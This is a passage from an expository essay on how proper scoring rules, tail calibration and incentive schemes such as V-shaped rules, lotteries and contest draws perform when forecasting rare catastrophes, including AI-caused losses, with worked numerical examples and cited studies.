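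The funder could ask for the whole distribution instead and calculate the tail index from it. Brehmer and Strokorb's second theorem closes off this route. Let G be the true distribution and F any distribution with a heavier tail. For every proper scoring rule, and for any margin, however small, some forecast has F's tail index and yet comes within that margin of the best possible expected score. To construct it, mix a small share λ of F into the truth, which gives F_λ = λF + (1 − λ)G. With S(F, G) again standing for the score that someone who believes G expects from stating F, and lower scores better, the cost of the mixture obeys

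$$S(F_\lambda,G)-S(G,G)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,\bigl(S(G,F)-S(F,F)\bigr).$$

The bracket on the right is the expected penalty for reporting G when F is true. It doesn't depend on λ, so the right-hand side shrinks to zero as λ does. The inequality follows from propriety. If F_λ were true, reporting F_λ would score at least as well on average as reporting G. So if F_λ scores worse than G in the share of cases that come from G, it must make up the difference in the share that come from F, and it can't make up more than the bracket.

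Under the CRPS, the penalty shrinks even faster, in proportion to λ². If reporting F would raise the expected CRPS by $10 billion, mixing in F with weight λ = 0.001 raises it by $10,000. Weighting the score does not help, since the theorem covers every proper rule. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) shows that using several scoring rules together doesn't help either.

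The theorem guarantees that an undetectable forecast exists, but it does not imply that any two forecasts with different tails score alike. Under a strictly proper rule, the truth still has the better expected score by some margin. Scores can also still assess the probability that a loss exceeds a fixed, finite threshold. As λ shrinks, the mixture's probability of a loss above $1 trillion approaches the true one, and the Brier score elicits that probability. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that the tail index is often only a tool for estimating something less extreme, such as a high quantile, which a score can assess. It therefore makes sense for a funder to ask about named thresholds up to the largest loss that matters, because a good score on losses of $1 billion does not guarantee a sound extrapolation to $1 trillion.

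Bladt and Øhlenschlæger get round the theorem by scoring ratios of extreme observations. They take the largest observations in a sample, divide each by the largest of the remaining ones, which serves as the threshold, and score the ratios against the power law that each forecaster's tail index implies. They prove that as the sample grows and the threshold moves further into the tail, the scores converge to values that favour the right index. With the logarithmic score, the best-scoring index is the one given by the Hill estimator, a standard formula for estimating tail indices.

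The method needs a great deal of data. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger drew samples from two heavy-tailed distributions with a true index of 1 and checked how often the score ranked 1 above 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. With 1,000 observations, the true value showed no clear advantage, even far into the tail. With 100,000, it scored better than the alternatives every time for one distribution, at every threshold they tried, but for the other it did so consistently only at the highest thresholds. A record of that size is realistic for insurance claims but not for losses from AI accidents.

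### Whether weighting helps to find the better forecaster

Lerch and colleagues doubt that a weighted score is better than an ordinary one at showing who forecasts the tail well. Their argument concerns the Diebold–Mariano test, the usual way of comparing two forecasters. The test divides the average difference between the two forecasters' scores by its standard error, and a large enough result is taken to show that one forecaster is better.

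The Neyman–Pearson lemma applies when one of two fully specified distributions generated the data. It shows that, among all tests with the same rate of false alarms, the one most likely to detect the right distribution sums the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities over all observations. If the distributions are two competing forecasts, this sum is the difference between their total logarithmic scores. So when one of the forecasts is true, the ordinary logarithmic score is close to the best possible basis for a test, and weighting can only discard information. The Diebold–Mariano test falls slightly short of the optimum because it has to estimate its cut-off from the data.

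Lerch and colleagues checked this with a simulation that compared the true forecast, a normal distribution, with a Student t distribution of the same variance but heavier tails. They focused on the far left tail and chose the sample size so that on average five observations fell there, which means 500 observations for a region with a 1% chance. At extreme thresholds, the test based on the ordinary logarithmic score detected the difference much more often than the tests based on weighted scores. The two distributions also differ in the middle, so in the 1% example the roughly 495 observations outside the region help to tell them apart, but the weighted scores make little or no use of them.

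They then built a setup that should have suited weighted scores. All the forecasts agreed on the negative half of the range, none of those compared was exactly true, and every sample had 100 observations. When the truth was normal, the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored likelihood did better as the threshold rose, correctly favouring a half-and-half mixture of the normal and a heavy-tailed distribution over the heavy-tailed distribution itself. When the truth was heavy-tailed, the mixture was a better forecast than the normal, but tests using the same two scores favoured the normal more often as the threshold rose. In both cases the scores moved towards the lighter tail, so their success in the first case may have had little to do with which forecast was better.

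Real data gave a milder result. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models that forecast quarterly US economic growth and inflation from the start of 1985 to the middle of 2011. On the ordinary CRPS, the best was a simple model that lets its coefficients and the economy's volatility drift over time. It scored 0.292 for growth one quarter ahead, against 0.330 for the same kind of model with both held constant. When they scored only the quarters of very low growth, about a tenth of the total, the constant model did better, at 0.654 against 0.659. When they scored only the quarters of high inflation, all four models appeared to forecast better a year ahead than for the current quarter. Both results show the forecaster's dilemma. The threshold-weighted CRPS mostly restored the sensible ranking, but the evidence for it was generally weaker than under the ordinary CRPS.

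Holzmann and Klar reply that Lerch and colleagues were testing the wrong hypothesis. Someone who weights a region wants to ignore errors outside it, so a forecast that is right in the region and badly wrong elsewhere should count as equally good as one that is right everywhere. The test should determine which of the two forecasts matches the truth inside the region, including the region's total probability, whatever the truth is outside. Many distributions then fit each hypothesis, so the simple form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma doesn't apply. Holzmann and Klar prove that a test based on the censored likelihood is more powerful than one based on any other rule that depends only on the forecast inside the region. It also has the highest worst-case power of any test with the same false-alarm rate.

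In one of their simulations, they drew 100 observations from a normal distribution and compared a forecast whose only error was in the left tail with its mirror image, whose only error was in the right tail. Ordinary scores treat the two as equally good, and tests based on them favoured the first forecast only about 2.5% of the time, the rate expected by chance. But in the right tail the first forecast is perfect and the second is wrong, and several weighted scores detected this. The penalised likelihood did best. The conditional likelihood stopped working at very high thresholds because hardly any observations were left to score.

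The same pattern appeared in about 1,500 daily forecasts for Deutsche Bank's share price. A symmetric model and a skewed one were indistinguishable on the ordinary logarithmic score, with a test statistic of −0.39, where values beyond about 2 in either direction count as evidence of a difference. On the censored likelihood for losing days, the skewed model was better, with a statistic of 2.38. The symmetric model tended to do better for gains, and the two advantages cancelled in the ordinary score.

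The disagreement is about whether accuracy outside the region is evidence of accuracy inside it. If one model generated all the data, ordinary days provide evidence about disasters, and discarding them wastes information. A funder who suspects that forecasters can be excellent on ordinary questions and hopeless on catastrophes has good reason to agree with Holzmann and Klar. But their theorem only shows how to make the best use of the available observations. In the Deutsche Bank example, the loss region contained 30% of all days. If each observation has a 0.1% chance of falling in the region, 100 observations will usually include none from it.

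Many systems forecast several quantities over time by producing a set of simulated paths, with no formula for the density, so the censored likelihood can't score these forecasts. Redhead, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Signature-Kernel Based Evaluation Metrics for Robust Probabilistic and Tail-Event Forecasting*, extend censoring to them by replacing uninteresting paths with a single reference path before scoring. They tested whether the score selects the forecasting model that leads to the best decisions. In an investment task, a version designed for the task did so in 16 of 20 trials, while the CRPS and the other standard scores never did. In a task about planning computing capacity, the task-specific version succeeded in all 20 trials, but so did two of the standard scores. The rule is still proper, so Brehmer and Strokorb's theorem applies to it too.

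### When nothing happens, the lowest forecast wins

Lerch and colleagues explain why their weighted scores came to favour the lighter tail. When the threshold is higher than every observation, the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored likelihood depend only on how much probability each forecaster gave to the region above it, so the forecaster who gave the least ranks first.

The same thing happens with a yes/no question. Suppose a catastrophe has a true chance of 1% a year. The probability of no catastrophe in ten years is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and the probability of exactly one is about 9%. Each of four forecasters gives a probability that stays the same from year to year.

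| Yearly forecast | Logarithmic score, no event in ten years | Logarithmic score, one event | Brier score, no event in ten years | Brier score, one event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | infinite | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.010 | 6.92 | 0.00001 | 0.998 |
| 1% | 0.101 | 4.70 | 0.001 | 0.981 |
| 5% | 0.513 | 3.46 | 0.025 | 0.925 |

These scores are totals over the decade, and lower is better. The forecaster who was right, at 1%, does not come first whether the catastrophe happens once or not at all. If it doesn't happen, the forecaster who said zero comes first. If it happens once, the one who said 5% does, because one event in ten years is closer to 5% than to 1%.

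If a decade passes without the event, no choice of weights can make a higher forecast score better than a lower one. Any proper scoring rule for a yes/no question then adds up the weighted penalties for false alarms at every cut-off below the forecast, and the weights can't be negative. The weights affect only the size of the gap between the scores.

This does not contradict propriety. Suppose the true annual probability is 1%. On the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says 1% each year finishes a quiet decade 0.09 behind one who says 0.1%, but finishes 2.2 ahead if there is one event. On average he gains about 0.14 on her per decade, so the honest forecast has the better expected score. But if the funder renews contracts according to the ranking, the contract goes to whoever gave the lowest forecast in nine decades out of ten. The chance of having seen at least one event reaches one half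 only after 69 years.

The quiet decade is weak evidence for the lower forecast. Ten years without an event are about 1.09 times as probable if the true annual chance is 0.1% as if it is 1%, and the logarithm of that ratio is the 0.09 gap in the logarithmic score. Someone who began with even odds between the two forecasts should move to about 52 to 48, so ranking first on this evidence does not prove skill.

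By the usual 5% standard, the funder rejects a forecast if the observed result would have had a probability of 5% or less had the forecast been right. If the forecaster gives a probability p on each of n independent questions and none of the events happens, the funder can reject the forecasts only when (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. This requires 29 questions when p is 10%, 299 when it is 1%, and 2,995 when it is 0.1%, or roughly 3/p.

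Even 299 questions might not be enough to reject a forecast that is too high. If the true chance is 0.1%, the probability that all 299 pass without an event is only 74%, so about a quarter of the time the test would fail to reject a forecast of 1%, which is ten times too high. A forecast that is too low can be rejected much sooner, but the funder learns this from a catastrophe. One event among the first 51 questions is enough to reject 0.1%, because if that forecast were right, an event would occur that early less than 5% of the time.

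These numbers hold only if the questions are independent. Suppose a forecaster answers 299 questions about whether AI will cause a disaster in different countries this year. If one faulty system used everywhere would cause all the disasters at once, the 299 questions provide little more evidence than one would. A funder could instead pool questions about smaller, more frequent events, but this helps only to the extent that the events are connected to the catastrophe and not too strongly connected to one another.

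### Tail calibration

The funder can check one forecaster's probabilities against what happened instead of ranking forecasters. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events she gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. Ordinary calibration checks can completely miss errors in the tail. In *A Primer on Tail Calibration*, Hannaoui invents two forecasters of mortgage defaults over 24 months that include the 2008 financial crisis. One misses all four of the worst months, yet the outcome falls within his stated range 83% of the time, compared with 80% for the forecaster who anticipated them.

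Allen and colleagues therefore define calibration for the tail alone and check occurrence and severity separately. For occurrence, they divide the number of outcomes that exceeded a high threshold by the sum of the probabilities the forecaster gave for exceeding it. If she gave each of 1,000 losses a 1% chance of exceeding $10 billion, about ten should exceed it. If 20 do, the ratio is 2 and she has underestimated the risk by half. For severity, they look only at the outcomes that exceeded the threshold and find where each falls in the distribution she predicted for such cases. If her forecast is right, about a tenth of them should fall in the most severe tenth of that distribution, and likewise for every other tenth.

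Both checks are necessary. A forecaster who halves the probability of every outcome above the threshold gets the severity right and the occurrence wrong. Another may predict the right number of disasters on average but expect each one to be much smaller than it is. Allen and colleagues require the agreement to hold in the limit, as the threshold rises towards the largest possible outcome. Their definition therefore addresses the extreme tail, which scores cannot assess according to Brehmer and Strokorb. In practice everyone has to stop at a finite threshold, so *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) treats the difference between its own fixed-threshold definition and theirs as largely irrelevant.

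Allen and colleagues applied the checks to 81,548 one-day forecasts of rainfall at 112 weather stations in central Europe. They compared a set of 51 simulations from the European weather centre, a smoothed version of it, and a statistically corrected version. The correction made the forecasts much more reliable overall, but all three versions had tails that were too light, and the error grew as the threshold rose from 5 to 15 millimetres.

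*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) shows what the checks add to a score. It compares forecasts for all the world's land in 2022, using thresholds fixed in advance from 1979–2017 temperatures to avoid selecting cases by outcome. The table gives results for forecasts three days ahead. An occurrence ratio above 1 means that records happened more often than the forecasts implied.

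| Forecast | Occurrence ratio for record heat | Brier score on records, improvement over the physics simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Physics simulations | 1.48 | – |
| Physics simulations with statistical correction | 0.72 | 14% |
| WeatherNext 2, an AI model | about 0.97 | 24% |

The correction improved the score, but it also turned a large underestimate into a large overestimate, with about 1.4 records forecast for every one that occurred. This overestimate is visible in the ratio of forecast to observed records but not in the score. An agency that looked only at how many records its forecasts missed wouldn't notice it either, because the corrected simulations missed 9–16% of records entirely, about as few as the AI model, while the uncorrected ones missed 39–45%.

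Once forecasters know the direction of an error, they can try to correct it. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (Shahroudi and Kull, 2026) does this for a single threshold chosen in advance, which is closer to a funder's needs than the limit in Allen and colleagues' definition. The method uses past forecasts and outcomes to learn one correction for the chance of passing the threshold and another for the severity beyond it, without changing the relative probabilities below it. Across eight datasets, this improved calibration at the threshold but somewhat worsened proper scores and calibration over the whole range. The method learns the severity correction only from cases that passed the threshold, and there may be few of them. If there are 20, sorting them into ten groups leaves two in each. To avoid fitting noise, the method can apply only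 part of the estimated correction.

A funder could use tail calibration to audit forecasters but should not base their pay on it. A forecaster who knows only the long-run frequency of disasters and reports it every time passes the basic check. Allen and colleagues show that grouping cases by what was knowable in advance exposes this ignorance, although each group then has fewer cases. A forecaster whose probabilities add up to more than the number of events so far could also bring the total back into line by reporting lower probabilities than she believes, which a proper score gives her no incentive to do.

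The main limitation is that the checks need events. After a decade without any, the occurrence ratio is zero whether a forecaster said 0.1% or 1%, and there is no severity to check. By the usual rule for counts, estimating the ratio to within about 20% takes around 100 events. That means 10,000 independent questions if the true chance is 1%, and 100,000 if it is 0.1%.

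## How much research a payment can buy on a rare event

*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) models a forecaster's decision about whether to research an event, such as a catastrophe, before reporting its probability. She starts from a prior, the probability she would give before doing any research, which the funder knows. She can pay a fixed cost to learn something that changes her belief. She then reports a probability, and the funder pays her by a proper scoring rule once it is known whether the event happened. Every payment must lie between zero and a cap B, because otherwise the funder could make any research worthwhile by multiplying the payments. The funder can't see whether she did the research, so she does it only if it raises her expected pay by more than it costs her. Li and colleagues look for the proper rule that makes this rise as large as possible.

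### The ceiling on what research can earn

Under any rule that pays between 0 and B, research on a rare event adds little to a forecaster's expected pay. Perfect research would tell her for certain whether the event will happen. If it won't, she reports zero and earns the same as a colleague who skipped the research and reported zero. If it will, she earns at most B more than the colleague. The event has prior probability μ, so perfect research adds at most μB to her expected pay. Weaker research can't add more, because a forecaster with perfect research could always ignore part of what she knows.

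If the payment is capped at $1 million, a forecaster with a prior of 0.1% can expect to gain at most $1,000 from research. A forecaster with a prior of 1% can expect to gain up to $10,000 under the same cap, so forecasters who already think the event is more likely have a stronger incentive to do research.

### The V-shaped rule

Research on a catastrophe seldom gives anything close to foresight. Suppose instead that it moves the forecaster's belief from 0.1% to either 0% or 0.2%, with equal chance. The quadratic rule pays the cap, here $1 million, times one minus the Brier score. Without research, she expects $999,001. After research, she expects $1,000,000 if her belief has fallen to zero and $998,004 if it has risen to 0.2%. The average is $999,002, so the research raises her expected payment by one dollar.

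Now let the funder use these payments, again with a $1 million cap:

| Report | Payment if the catastrophe happens | Payment if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | $0 | $1,001 |
| 0.1% or above | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Without research she expects $1,000 from either kind of report. With research she expects $1,001 when her belief falls to zero and $2,000 when it rises to 0.2%. The average is about $1,500, so the same research now earns her about $500.

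Li and colleagues prove that no proper rule with the same cap does better, and the reason is geometric. For any fixed report, expected pay is a straight line when plotted against belief. An honest forecaster always gets the highest of these lines, so her expected pay is a curve that bends upwards. Research is worth the average height of the curve over the beliefs it might produce, minus its height at the prior. Keep the heights at 0, at the prior and at 1, and replace the curve between them with straight segments. The segments lie on or above the old curve, so pay after research can only rise, while pay without research stays the same. Li and colleagues show that this straightening never breaks the cap. The result is a V with its kink at the prior, and the gain from research is

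$$\frac{B}{\max(\mu,\,1-\mu)}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(r-\mu,\,0)\bigr],$$

where r is the belief after research. For a rare event the fraction is almost exactly B, so research earns roughly the cap times the average upward revision. In the example the belief rises by 0.1 percentage points half the time, which gives 0.05% of a million dollars.

The quadratic rule pays the cap times the variance of the new belief, which is one in a million for a belief that moves by 0.1 percentage points. It spreads its weight evenly over the cut-offs described earlier, from 0 to 1, and only a five-hundredth of that range lies between the beliefs this research could produce. The V-shaped rule puts all its weight on one cut-off, the prior.

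This is the best theoretical case for concentrating incentives on small probabilities. The V-shaped rule multiplies the reward for research by 500 without raising the cap, and the funder expects to pay a forecaster who does the research about $1,500, compared with $999,000 under the quadratic rule. But the incentive depends entirely on the million dollars due after a catastrophe, and a forecaster who doubts that anyone would pay it will report a low number and collect her $1,001. The reward for research also remains modest. If the research cost her $10,000, the funder would need a cap of about $20 million to make it worth doing.

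### What the funder learns from it

Under the V-shaped rule, all reports below the 0.1% prior earn the same payment, as do all reports above it. The funder therefore learns only whether the forecaster's belief is above or below the prior, and can't distinguish a belief of 0.2% from one of 20%. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a tiny share of a strictly proper rule makes honest reporting uniquely best while barely weakening the incentive, but the added reward for precision is also tiny.

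A funder who needs an actual probability has to spread the weight over a band of low cut-offs. One way is to use the logarithmic rule but treat reports below 0.01% as 0.01% and reports above 1% as 1%. The rule is then bounded, stays proper, and rewards precise reports within the band. The table compares it with the other rules, including the beta rule for a funder who would start spending at 0.5%. Each rule is capped at $1 million, and the prior is 0.1%.

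| Rule | Gain from research that moves the belief to 0% or 0.2% | Gain from perfect foresight | What it rewards her for distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | $1 | $999 | All probabilities equally |
| Beta, α = 1, β = 199 | $82 | $906 | Mainly those below about 1% |
| Logarithmic, confined to 0.01%–1% | $140 | $695 | Those from 0.01% to 1% |
| V-shaped, kink at 0.1% | $500 | $1,000 | Only above or below 0.1% |

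Perfect foresight is worth nearly as much under the quadratic rule as under the V-shaped one. The choice of rule matters because real research moves beliefs only a little. The band rules lose most of the V-shaped rule's advantage but still pay about 100 times as much for such research as the quadratic rule does. A funder could also put nine-tenths of the cap on the V-shaped rule and one-tenth on the confined logarithmic rule, for a gain of about $464.

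The funder also has to know the prior. If she puts the kink at 0.3%, both 0% and 0.2% lie below it and the research earns nothing. Li and colleagues prove that misplacing the kink reduces the incentive, as a share of the cap, by at most three times the error. That bound is reassuring in their main application, where students grade one another's work and the average mark might be 0.8. It doesn't help with a rare event, because an error of 0.2 percentage points allows a loss of $6,000, twelve times the whole incentive.

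A funder who knows nothing about the prior cannot find a safe substitute for the tailored rule either. If the best tailored rule gives a gain of c, as a share of the cap, the quadratic rule always gives at least c². Li and colleagues show that, when c is small, no rule fixed in advance can guarantee more than about 8c². In the example, where the tailored rule gives $500, the quadratic rule guarantees 25 cents and no fixed rule can guarantee more than about two dollars. This result assumes that the prior could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A funder who is confident that it lies between 0.01% and 1% can do much better by using a band rule. But published estimates of the risk from AI differ so widely that no single kink suits every forecaster, and a narrow band would leave some of them out.

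### Penalties instead of prizes

The ceiling follows from requiring every payment to lie between zero and the cap. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design* (Chen and Yu, 2021) requires only that an honest forecaster's expected payment lie in that range. When the funder knows what the research could show, the best rule again has its kink at the prior, but a forecaster with perfect foresight now earns the whole cap instead of a thousandth of it. With a cap of $1 million on the average payment, the research in the example is worth about $500,500.

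A forecaster who reports less than 0.1% receives $1 million if nothing happens but owes $999 million if the catastrophe occurs, which nobody could collect. If the funder scales down all the payments until the best and worst outcomes are $1 million apart, the research is worth $500 again. The incentive depends on how much the forecaster's report changes her pay after the catastrophe, whether through a prize or a fine.

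Penalties do save the funder money. A forecaster who does no research now expects to earn nothing, whereas the earlier V-shaped rule paid her $1,000 for taking part. If forecasters posted a bond before reporting, then on average the funder would pay only for information, and it would already hold the money owed by anyone who had dismissed the risk.

### Research in small steps

A forecaster who gathers evidence bit by bit must decide each time whether the next piece is worth gathering. Chen and Yu compare scoring rules for this case as the evidence accumulates. When the funder knows only that each piece moves the forecaster's belief by at least some minimum amount, whatever its current probability, the quadratic rule is best among smooth rules. When each piece is like another flip of a coin whose bias the forecaster wants to learn, the logarithmic rule is best.

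The coin model is closer to the study of rare events, where the evidence is often that nothing went wrong. After a given number of flips, the variance of the next change in belief is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the current belief. The logarithmic rule weights a cut-off at p by 1/(p(1 − p)), so the two factors cancel and the next flip is worth as much at 0.1% as at 50%. Under the quadratic rule, it is worth about 250 times less at 0.1% than at 50%. The logarithmic rule achieves this only because its penalties have no limit, so a capped payment can't use it unaltered.

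Eric Neyman, Georgy Noarov and Matthew Weinberg study how accurate the final forecast will be. In their model, set out in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), the forecaster predicts whether a biased coin will land heads tomorrow and can flip it today as often as she likes, at a fixed cost per flip. They define an "incentivization index" for each proper rule, prove that it measures the expected error of her forecast when she chooses the most profitable number of flips, and find the rule with the lowest index. The result doesn't carry over directly to catastrophes because, as Chen and Yu note, the forecaster begins with no idea of the coin's bias. If every bias is equally likely, only one coin in a hundred lands heads less than 1% of the time, so the winning rule ranks first almost entirely because of its accuracy on the other coins.

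The belief can also drift while the research goes on. Li and Libgober (2023), in *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn*, consider an analyst who searches a company's records for a red flag. Each month without one makes her a little more confident that the company is sound. If her belief in a disaster has drifted from 0.1% to 0.05%, a V-shaped rule with its kink at 0.1% gives her no reason to look for evidence that would raise it only to 0.08%. Li and Libgober show that rewarding a single report at the end works as well as adjusting the reward every month if the evidence would settle the question, or if any evidence she finds would always move her belief in the same direction. Rewards for interim reports can help when the evidence is inconclusive and could point either way. Research on AI risk probably fits this last case, since one evaluation may be alarming and the next reassuring, and neither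 settles much.

### Several questions under one cap

Pooling questions raises the ceiling to the cap times the chance that at least one of the events happens. This is because the colleague who reports zero on every question now loses out if any of them happens.

Suppose 100 kinds of disaster each have a 0.1% chance, and at most one can happen. Research would rule out 99 of them and leave the last with a 10% chance. If the funder splits a $1 million cap equally among the questions and scores each with its own V-shaped rule, the research adds about $990 to the forecaster's expected pay. If she instead names one disaster and receives the full million if it happens, her expected pay is $1,000 without research and $100,000 with it, a gain of $99,000. This is a simple form of what Li and colleagues call a choose-and-report rule, in which the forecaster decides after her research which question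 will count. They prove that scoring each of n questions separately can be worse than the best rule by a factor proportional to n.

The funder again gives up information, because it learns about one disaster and nothing about the other 99. The example also assumes that one piece of research covers the whole list. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) studies a forecaster who chooses how many questions to work on, each of which takes its own amount of effort. It shows that in every case, at least one of two simple rules achieves a fixed fraction of the best possible result. One rule adds up the scores on the separate questions and cuts the total off at the cap. The other pays the full cap if the reports reach a set standard and nothing otherwise.

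Their model assumes that every question starts at even odds, which leaves out the difficulty of rare events. If research costing c reveals the answer with probability ρ and otherwise shows nothing, a question at even odds needs a cap of 2c/ρ. A question with a prior of 0.1% needs 1,000c/ρ, which is 500 times as much. The all-or-nothing rule also fails if the standard is the number of correct answers, because someone who says "no" to 100 questions about one-in-a-thousand events will usually get all of them right without doing any research.

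### Forecasters who dislike risk

The calculations so far assume that the forecaster cares only about her average pay, which is hard to believe when the stakes are high enough to pay for research. A forecaster with fairly ordinary caution might accept about $43,800 in cash in place of an even chance of $100,000. If she believes the probability of the event is 0.1%, her best report under the quadratic rule with a $1 million cap is about 6.9%, because it gives up a little of her nearly certain million for some protection against losing almost all of it. With a cap of $10,000 her best report is 0.105%, which is harmless, but the research in the example is then worth one cent.

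The V-shaped rule distorts her report in the opposite direction. A low report is now the safe choice, with its $1,001 payment, and a 0.2% chance of a million dollars is worth only about $400 to her. She reports below the prior unless her belief exceeds 0.5%, so research that could raise her belief only to 0.2% is worth nothing to her.

Liu and Saona derive the rules that restore honesty when the funder knows how much risk the forecaster will bear. The strongest of them still has its kink at the prior. For this forecaster, the funder could cut the payment for a low report from $1,001 to $199 and keep the million for a high report followed by a catastrophe. She would then report honestly, and the research would be worth about $100 to her. Liu and Saona's strongest rule works the other way round:

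| Report | Payment if the catastrophe happens | Payment if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.1% or above | $1,000,000 | about $972,000 |

Without research, she is willing to give up $28,000 to avoid the risk. Research that brings her belief down to zero lets her keep that money, so it is worth about $13,300 to her, well over the $1,000 ceiling for people who are indifferent to risk. But the funder must pay her close to a million dollars whatever happens, so it would be far cheaper to hire her by the month, if anyone could check that she did the work.

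In practice the funder won't know how risk-averse each forecaster is. Liu and Saona prove that a rule with fixed money payments can be proper at every degree of risk aversion only if it pays the same for nearly all reports on the same side of 50%. Such a rule can reveal whether a forecaster thinks an event is more likely than not, which is no use for forecasting a rare catastrophe.

Paying in lottery tickets avoids the problem. The score sets the forecaster's chance of winning a fixed prize, and she prefers a higher chance however cautious she is. According to *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), this leaves one assumption, that the prize is worth as much to her if the event happens as if it doesn't, while the quadratic rule also requires indifference to risk. That assumption is least safe for a catastrophe. If she expects money to be worth less afterwards, she does best to understate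 the risk, just as she does when she doubts that anyone would pay her. The lottery also requires people to treat a chance of winning a chance as a single probability, and economists still debate whether assuming this is better than assuming indifference to risk.

### Prizes for the top few places

Most forecasting contests rank the entrants and reward the best, rather than paying each entrant according to their score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) lists good reasons for this. One large prize attracts attention and costs less to administer than hundreds of small payments. But entrants then care more about their place than their score, as in the York football tournaments.

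Suppose 200 forecasters all believe a rare event has a 0.1% chance, and a single prize goes to the best score. If the other 199 report honestly, an entrant who says zero wins unless the event happens, which raises her chance of winning from one in 200 to 99.9%. Once everyone says zero, they draw lots for the prize. An entrant who said 50% instead would win only if the event occurred, a chance of one in 1,000. That is worse than her one-in-200 chance in the draw, but it would be better than her chance in a draw against 2,000 rivals. A small contest therefore produces only zeros, a large one also produces a few large overestimates, and nobody in either has a reason to report 0.1%.

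Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 college basketball forecasting contest on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. He modelled the games, then modelled what his competitors were likely to submit, and chose the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated how much forecasters gain from such tactics. In one simulation, a forecaster who knew the true distributions competed against 30 others on five questions about quantities, scored by the formula Metaculus used. She finished in the top three 13.46% of the time when she reported honestly, 16.2% when she distorted one answer, and 17.3% when she distorted two. With about ten questions, distorting one answer gained much less. They also simulated 10,000 contests of ten yes/no questions. The most successful entrants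 were skilled forecasters who picked the question nearest to 50% and randomly changed their answer to 0% or 100%. Honest forecasters of the same skill reached the top five less often than lucky unskilled ones.

Sempere and Lawsen found another distortion, unrelated to ranks, that bears directly on catastrophes. Good Judgment Open averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the days that a question stayed open, and a question closed as soon as the event happened. The first days' forecasts therefore counted far more if the event happened early than if the question ran its full length. This accidentally reproduced the outcome weighting that makes forecasters overstate risks. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks and otherwise can't happen during the year. A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 74% for those two weeks. Similarly, someone who sees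 a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe on the first day of a two-year question, and none afterwards, gets the best expected score by opening with 42%. The remedy is to weight each day by the question's full planned length. The company behind the site told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew of the flaw, and that the platform its own professional forecasters used had a proper scoring rule.

No adjustment of the ranking formula will cure the trouble with prizes. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always make honesty strictly best if it picks its winner without chance. Such a contest has a limited number of possible results, while a forecaster has infinitely many probabilities to choose from, so she can't always strictly prefer the true one. Their solution is to draw the winner by lot. With n forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, each one's chance of winning is

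$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1+\text{her own score}-\text{the average score of the others}\right).$$

The forecasters' chances of winning always add up to one. A forecaster can't influence the others' scores, so she does best by maximising her own expected score, and under a strictly proper rule she does that by reporting honestly. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter because she either wins the single prize or doesn't.

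The formula encourages honest forecasts but weakens the incentive to do research, because it divides that incentive among the entrants. With 100 forecasters, a $1 million prize and the quadratic score, the research in the example raises the forecaster's chance of winning by one in 100 million, which is worth one cent. With the V-shaped score, it is worth five dollars. The draw also does little to favour better forecasters of a rare event, because they all have almost the same score, and so almost the same chance of winning, unless the event happens.

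For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues hold a separate draw on each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most draws. As the number of questions grows, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches certainty. Forecasters still do best by reporting their true beliefs, provided that the answer to one question tells them nothing about the others, which isn't the case for disasters that share a cause.

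Sempere and Lawsen also recommend lottery tickets, but they point out a dilemma over how many a good score should earn. If the number rises slowly with the score, entrants may as well copy the consensus, but if it rises steeply, they again have an incentive to exaggerate. Recognition can also undermine the scheme, since the career benefit of coming first may be worth more to a forecaster than the prize money. They suggest keeping the winners anonymous, and expect that the organisers would then have to offer more money to compensate.

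## What happened when forecasting models were trained on weighted scores

The proofs assume a forecaster who cares only about her expected score, and a statistical model comes closer to this than any person does. Training a model means adjusting its coefficients until its forecasts of past events get the best average score. If researchers change only the scoring rule and keep the data and the form of the model the same, any change in the forecasts comes from the rule. Meteorologists have run this experiment several times with forecasts of strong winds.

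### British winds

Wessel and colleagues worked with 48-hour wind speed forecasts for 124 weather stations in the United Kingdom. The Met Office, the national weather service, runs its physics simulation 18 times from slightly different starting conditions. The simulations have systematic errors, so forecasters usually correct them with a simple statistical model. The main version of this model treats the wind speed as a draw from a bell curve cut off at zero. The curve's centre and width depend on the average and spread of the 18 simulations and on the time of year. Wessel and colleagues fitted the model's coefficients to forecasts from April 2019 to December 2020 and tested it on forecasts from January 2021 to March 2022.

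Wessel and colleagues first trained a model on an improper rule, the CRPS multiplied by a weight that depends on the wind that occurred. Winds above the 90th percentile, the speed that only a tenth of observations exceed, got full weight, and calmer winds got progressively less. Other researchers had used similar weights to train models to predict heavy rain. On test days with winds above the 90th percentile, the new model's CRPS was 26.3% better than that of a model trained on the ordinary CRPS. But its Brier score for whether the wind would exceed that level was 18% worse, because it predicted strong winds far too often, as the hedging proof implies. Comparing the models only on windy days would therefore have led to the wrong choice. They also note that putting extra copies of rare cases into the training data, a common remedy in machine learning, has a similar effect.

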